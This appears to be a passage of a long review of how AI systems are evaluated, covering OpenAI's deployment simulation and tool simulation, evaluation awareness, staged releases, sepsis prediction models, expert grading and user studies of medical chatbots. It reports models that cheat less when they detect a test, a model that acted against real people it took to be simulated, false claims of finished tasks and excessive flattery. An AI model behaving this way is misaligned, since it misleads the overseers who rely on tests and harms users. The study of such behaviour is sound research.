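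The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.4. It improved the simulation after the release and registered a new set on 20 April, one day before it first looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts therefore came too late to inform the decision to release. The original set had beaten estimates based on difficult prompts in 7 of 9 categories, which could be chance (p = 0.13). In the final analysis the count was 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), after the team fixed a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

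There is less evidence that the method finds new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment that the team knows of in ChatGPT during these releases. An audit of simulated conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but the team ran that audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the team found nothing new in the real conversations and concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, which one success in hindsight only weakly supports. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, because sample size limits it as it does every test.

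### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the type of conversation then matched real use, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. In the original run, GPT-5.4 had continued GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing the two runs isolates the effect of changes in what people wrote.

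The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, and the team has since dealt with this. If that is right, later forecasts should be better, but the figure of 2.5 comes from one release in which people used ChatGPT much as before. If a new feature attracted different users or tasks, forecasts based on old conversations could be much less accurate.

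For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect OpenAI's edits to the models' standing instructions. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now thinks the most recent ones might have served better.

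### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to test on realistic inputs than chat models. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, and in one session it may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times. Each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which testers can rarely recreate exactly. If they connect an unreleased model to live systems instead, it may delete or leak data during the test.

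Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. When the new model called a program that needed no network, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

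To check the realism, researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all four aids. GPT-5.4 had also produced the simulated tool results, so it may have been a poor judge of its own mistakes. Better evidence of realism is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones. However, the tasks all came from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. A customer's agent that books travel or moves money depends on systems that nobody can copy as completely.

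OpenAI now uses the method for its releases. Its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 included forecasts for both ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal traffic. For the next generation, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has chapters on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and health benchmarks, which is sensible because a sample of ordinary use contains few determined attackers.

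### What outsiders can test with public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations that deployment simulation needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, examined whether outside researchers could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

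The old WildChat conversations predicted rates of behaviour better than one might expect. In the main study, the average error across three models was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model in the original conversations had behaved that way. But it was a weak guide to which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, as it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Individual predictions could also be far off, and Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about a factor of 11 in each direction to cover 95% of them.

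The predictions were worst where models act more like agents. Errors in six such categories, including false claims to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat is of little use here because two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies generally do not let them see a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for replies that conceal uncertainty, where the reasoning is often the only evidence. Sheahan and Carroll also ran their models with the same safety software that ChatGPT uses, whereas a researcher who accesses a model another way may be testing a different system.

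Outsiders can compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to probe for serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may mean that everyday failures are a guide to graver ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead also consist largely of everyday failures, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from OpenAI, its own developer. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

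### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. That may not be true if the model recognises that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test can get an excellent safety score but behave less safely with users.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation was a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading the model. The alignment tests in the table tempted the model to deceive or cheat, while the capability tests were mathematics benchmarks, programming benchmarks and similar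 tasks.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test, when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Traditional tests are easy to spot. The copy of the model that judged whether conversations were tests relied mostly on their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". It also misclassified some real conversations as tests, often because a student had pasted in homework or a user was trying out the model. The simulated conversations look realistic because people wrote them.

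In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a true forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the change of style could reveal to the new model that it is being tested. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring, because the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

In purpose-built tests, newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being evaluated. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Suspicion alone does not invalidate a test, because a model can still behave as it otherwise would, so the useful measurement is how much its behaviour changes.

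cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers rarely provide that figure. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema found almost nothing in the company's report about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment shows how one might find out. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a setting that invited them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while for its predecessor Fable 5.1 it went only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work with one setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, an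 obvious safety test of Fable 5.2 could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that treated real people as part of a simulation, on grounds that did not hold up, and acted against them. The paper advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning dismisses the situation as unreal. A model that attacks people whenever it believes they are simulated could attack real people by mistake.

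### Releasing in stages

No test before release fully reproduces real use, so developers can release a model gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged deployment and live monitoring should become the main means of control, though testing before release would still be necessary.

The most cautious stage is shadow running, the equivalent of the silent trial at St. Michael's Hospital. The new model answers live messages, but users see only the old model's replies. This avoids the two main sources of error in OpenAI's forecasts, because the messages are current and the new model can run on the real service's software. It still cannot show how people respond to the new model, because they never see its replies. With agents, shadow running has the same problem as simulation, because two models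 cannot both send the same email or delete the same file.

Next, a developer can give the system to a small group, such as its own staff or selected customers. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, and Fable 5 for everyone else, which has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Problems are easier to trace and fix when the group is small. After one of its models took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed some of those sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the actions and missed only minor ones. But the replay covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. Early users are also few and unrepresentative. Testing with engineers at an AI company will not show how a chatbot treats a frightened teenager, and Anthropic can learn little from its partners' use of Mythos 5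 about whether Fable 5's safeguards block legitimate requests.

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Both groups use the service in the same weeks, so a change in the news or the school calendar affects them equally, and a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new version. None of the earlier stages establishes cause as firmly. Detecting a change in rare failures takes a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 replies, a developer needs about 235,000 replies in each group.

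The results of an A/B test also depend on what the developer measures. Users may prefer a version that is worse for them, as they did in April 2025 when OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update that proved excessively flattering. A two-week test cannot detect emotional dependence that takes months to form. A/B tests also miss harm to people who never use the product, such as the target of a scam message the model helped to write, unless someone looks for it outside the company's data.

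## Why experts in the field of use must define a correct answer

Every test compares a system's output with an answer or outcome that someone has decided to treat as correct, which testers call the ground truth. Anyone can supply the ground truth for a sum, but if the system warns of sepsis, clinicians have to decide what counts as sepsis, how early a warning must come to be useful, which patients to include in the test, and how many false alarms to accept to catch one more case. A statistician can then calculate the accuracy, but the same model can look excellent or useless depending on those decisions.

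### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American patient-records software company, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers found 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution from 2018 and 2019. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites their results for alerts at a score of 6, which had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

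The 12% follows from the other two figures and the sepsis rate, which was 6.6 per 100 hospitalisations. The model caught 33% of those 6.6 cases, or about 2.2, and wrongly flagged 17% of the other 93.4 hospitalisations, or about 15.9. That makes about 18.1 alerts, of which 2.2, or 12%, were correct.

Much of the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's came from the choice of outcome, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill in different ways, and a case that every doctor missed may never appear on a bill. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,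 objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Michigan's poor result was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results differed widely between hospitals.

Even a correct alert may not help if the patient is getting timely treatment anyway. The model detected 843 of Michigan's 2,552 sepsis cases, but only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics.

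### Warnings that come after treatment has begun

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model's accuracy depended on such late warnings. They calculated the same statistics three times for 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
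|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. So even a test that excluded scores from after the criteria were met still included many from after a doctor had acted.

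The last row may slightly understate the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues counted blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment, and doctors order these when they only suspect sepsis. When only antibiotics and fluids counted, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still far too low to be much use to a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

The formal onset time of sepsis may be too late a target for prediction models. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models are trained to predict. A model that forecast Sepsis-3 perfectly, three hours ahead, would have prompted treatment about four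 hours later than these clinicians wanted. The study used only eight cases, and the true gap may be smaller because people reading a written case know that something is probably wrong with the patient.

### The revised model and its three definitions of sepsis

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version's was between 0.65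 and 0.84. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so it has largely overcome the fault that Kamran and colleagues found.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the choice of outcome still matters. They ran the revised model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, and scored it on the same patients against each of three common definitions of sepsis.

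| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Official quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC (0.94) and the longest warning, but its positive predictive value (5.9%) is much lower than that of Sepsis-3, partly because fewer than half as many patients count as septic under SEP-1. A supplier could therefore promote the system, and a critic could fault it, using accurate figures. The choice between the definitions depends on what the hospital wants from an alert, which cannot be calculated from these data.

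### Choosing the patients and the threshold

The choice of patients can change the result just as much. Of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, 68% ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Most of these patients were clearly not septic, and ranking them below the sick raises a model's AUROC. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and this lower figure is the relevant one for a ward doctor.

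Exclusions deserve the same attention. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model works once it has data, but a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the model will miss has to count the excluded cases.

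Researchers also have to choose whether to count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 31,951 hospitalisations, using the revised model without local retraining. To count patients, the researchers took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. To count individual scores, they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was then 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

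The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a nurse sees alerts as they arrive and cannot pick the best one afterwards. But 0.62 is probably too low for hospitals that retrain the model. Dutta and colleagues retrained it and found 0.84 when they judged individual scores over eight hours, although they did not combine the hours in the same way.

A threshold expresses how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. Suppose clinicians judge a missed case to be k times as bad as a false alarm. If the harm of a false alarm counts as 1, then for a patient whose risk is p, staying silent has an expected harm of k × p and sounding the alarm has an expected harm of 1 − p. The alarm is worth sounding when k × p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + k). If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is a 10% risk. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader,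 Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes the harms that go into k for sepsis, where a false alarm takes up nursing time and may expose someone to needless antibiotics, while a miss may lead to death.

Epic's score is not a probability, so a hospital has to find out from its own records what each score means before it sets an alarm threshold. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an assessment takes and who is free to do it.

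### When spending stands in for illness

A model can also predict its target accurately when the target is wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, because sick people's care generally costs more and insurers already record those costs.

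The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program treated the two groups alike when judged on cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the program did not treat them alike when judged on illness, because at the score that qualified patients for extra care automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

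Both results can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. At the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust and discrimination in the health system. The program treated lower spending as a sign of better health. The researchers calculated that without this distortion, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

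The fault arose even though the program had never used data on race. To find it, someone had to know that spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, and then check the scores against blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses. A larger test set would not have revealed the fault as long as the testers compared predicted costs with actual costs.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Mozilla's *UnitedHealth used a discriminatory algorithm for ranking care urgency* reports that New York regulators also investigated UnitedHealth over the program.

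A later federal rule bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, and gave health organisations until May 2025 to comply. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* criticises the rule because the duty to seek out risky tools covers only those with an input that measures a protected trait such as race. It could therefore miss a program like this one, which left race out.

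Software can now help to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same problem, and reports that records from 1,024 patients were enough to pick the least biased of three outcomes. The outcomes, which people still had to propose, were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

### Scoring rules for open-ended answers

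A sepsis alert can be marked right or wrong once everyone has accepted a definition of sepsis. A chatbot's reply to a worried parent is harder to mark, because it can be accurate but incomplete, or cover everything but alarm the parent so much that they stop reading. Chowdhury and Kumar, who test AI systems professionally, argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that users and experts should help write the test scenarios. Experts are also needed to write the marking scheme.

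*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses physicians' judgement to score AI replies in 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each describing something a reply should or should not do and worth between −10 and +10 points. An automated grader decides which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

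A physician's choice of marking criteria can decide which model scores highest. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they have chest pain, and two physicians write marking schemes that differ on one point. The first physician wants the chatbot to ask about other symptoms, while the second thinks questions would delay the ambulance.

| Criterion (invented example) | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
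| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | +10 |
| Explains the danger in plain words | +4 | +4 |
| Asks about other symptoms first | +6 | −6 |
| **Score of a reply that does all three** | 20/20 = 100% | 8/14 = 57% |
| **Score of a reply that asks nothing** | 14/20 = 70% | 14/14 = 100% |

OpenAI also used clinicians to judge replies directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies to messages from people in distress, and others rated the models' replies. Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where a user was becoming emotionally dependent on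 the chatbot. OpenAI had selected difficult conversations for this comparison, so the percentages do not measure the improvement for ordinary users.

### What disagreement does to a score

The clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement if they approved of most replies. For example, if each approved of 80% of replies at random, two of them would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

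Suppose, more charitably, that every reply has a correct verdict and that each clinician misses it with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 74% of the time, e is about 15%, and even a perfect grader would match any one clinician only about 85% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three clinicians would raise the share of correct verdicts to about 94%, which is a good reason to pay for more than one opinion.

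Mistakes of this kind also make improvements look smaller. If a model's true failure rate fell from 40% to 10%, clinicians with a 15% error rate would report a fall from 43% to 22%. The failure rate would appear to have halved when it had fallen by three quarters.

Extra opinions help less when experts disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies using the same instructions. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when their ratings have almost nothing in common, was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that one psychiatrist put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person talking, and the third cared more about the person's culture.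 An average of their scores would describe a standard that none of them held. Three psychiatrists cannot represent a profession, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat a single expert's rating as the truth.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Cross, Choma and Onofrey caution in *Bias in medical AI* (2024) that expert labels may reflect shared prejudices or poor standards of care. Where a later outcome is available, such as a biopsy result or a death, testers should check the experts' labels against it.

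### Whether automated graders can replace experts

If experts disagree this much, a developer may reasonably ask why it should pay them. Some studies find that automated graders agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. On HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts, and the model did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, used a panel of models as graders. The panel's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

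Scoring above the clinicians in the MedHELM comparison is weak evidence that a grader can judge medical safety. A simple program that measures how closely the wording of a reply resembles a reference answer also scored slightly above them, at 0.44. In HealthBench, the grader had an easier job than the physicians who wrote the test. It had to check whether a reply met a given criterion, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, after physicians had already decided that the criterion mattered.

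Graders do worse when they have to supply more of the judgement themselves. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, asked dietitians, mental health specialists and a model which of two answers was better. The specialists agreed with the model 68% of the time on diet and 64% on mental health, where chance would give 50%. Newer models may well do better, but a developer can only find out by asking specialists again. Even a grader with a high overall rate of agreement can miss most of the rare, dangerous replies.

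The evidence supports a division of labour in which experts write the criteria and settle disputed cases, graders apply the criteria at scale, and experts regularly mark a fresh sample without seeing the graders' verdicts. That sample should include replies the graders passed, because experts who read only flagged replies would not find the failures the graders missed.

The second sample also matters outside medicine, as legal research shows. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers on more than 200 questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, and the products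 have changed since.

Many of these errors cite a real case, so an automatic check that the case exists would not catch them. A checker needs legal knowledge to notice that the judges decided the opposite, or that a higher court has since overruled them. People who coded the same answers independently agreed 85% of the time, more often than OpenAI's clinicians did. Random coding mistakes tend to shrink a difference between two products, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 33%, but a gap of two or three points would have meant very little.

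## How users and supervisors change the result

Experts can define a good answer, but most systems help only if a person uses it sensibly. When someone asks a chatbot about a pain, they must supply the relevant facts, the model must answer well, and the person must recognise the good answer and act on it. Failures at these steps compound. If each of the four steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed together only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A test of the model alone checks only the second step.

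### A medical chatbot with and without its users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured these losses with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario.

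Participants read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
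| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 26 percentage points less often in conversation with participants than when given the written scenario. Participants' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so the larger loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The control group, who did not use the chatbots, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with chatbot users, which works out at no more than about 48% of answers. The groups did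 not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions, so the participants' own judgement added very little. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

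Missing information explains part of the loss described earlier. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the symptoms of gallstones who left out how bad the pain was, where it was and how often it came.

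The models were also at fault. The University of Oxford (2026), where Bean works, lists their sensitivity to small changes in wording among the main problems. For example, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants needed to name only one relevant condition and lost no marks for wrong guesses, so strict marking does not explain the low scores. The artificial setting might, because the participants were not ill. A person in real pain may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symptom checkers* that studies with written cases are not sufficient, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record real symptoms at home. Users are also less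 to blame for choosing the wrong action, because the models alone chose the right one only 56% of the time on average. Even a participant who followed a model's best advice would often have gone to the wrong place.

### What exam questions and simulated patients missed

Testing the models on exam questions would have been cheaper, but it would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the same models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, on conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly met the 60% pass mark for human candidates. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario, while the people who used it for that scenario scored below 20%. Exam questions supply all the facts and usually a short list of answers, so they don't test the two steps where the participants did worst.

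The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between a scenario's difficulty for simulated patients and its difficulty for people. For choosing an action, a 10-point increase in difficulty for simulated patients corresponded to an increase of only 2 or 3 points for people, with wide margins of error.

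Simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none, while real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations avoids this problem because real users wrote the messages. But it stops before anyone reads the new reply, so it could not have detected the larger of the two losses that Bean and colleagues found.

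### Whether newer chatbots lose less

The participants used these chatbots between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The old models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full case details, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most five percentage points. Larger gains would have to come from models asking better questions and giving answers that people can use.

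OpenAI told The Star that its current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. The best evidence that follow-up questions help comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation. The other four first asked for more information, using either the standard questions taught to medical students or questions the model chose itself.

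The four chatbots that interviewed users were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's first five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported from a clinician. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. So by asking questions, a chatbot can get much of the information that users leave out.

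The study does not show whether people made better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses. Users still have to judge which of the five to take seriously, and Bean's participants struggled to do this with two. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy figures also leave out most of those who never saw a clinician.

The way users describe an illness can worsen the advice they get, even from a newer product. In January 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, with 60 cases written by clinicians. They presented each case in 16 variations and compared the 960 replies with the judgement of three physicians, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The service's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies,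 a figure cited in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026). TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the service was more likely to suggest less urgent care when the user played down the symptoms or mentioned friends or relatives who did. The test did not involve patients, though real patients also play down their symptoms.

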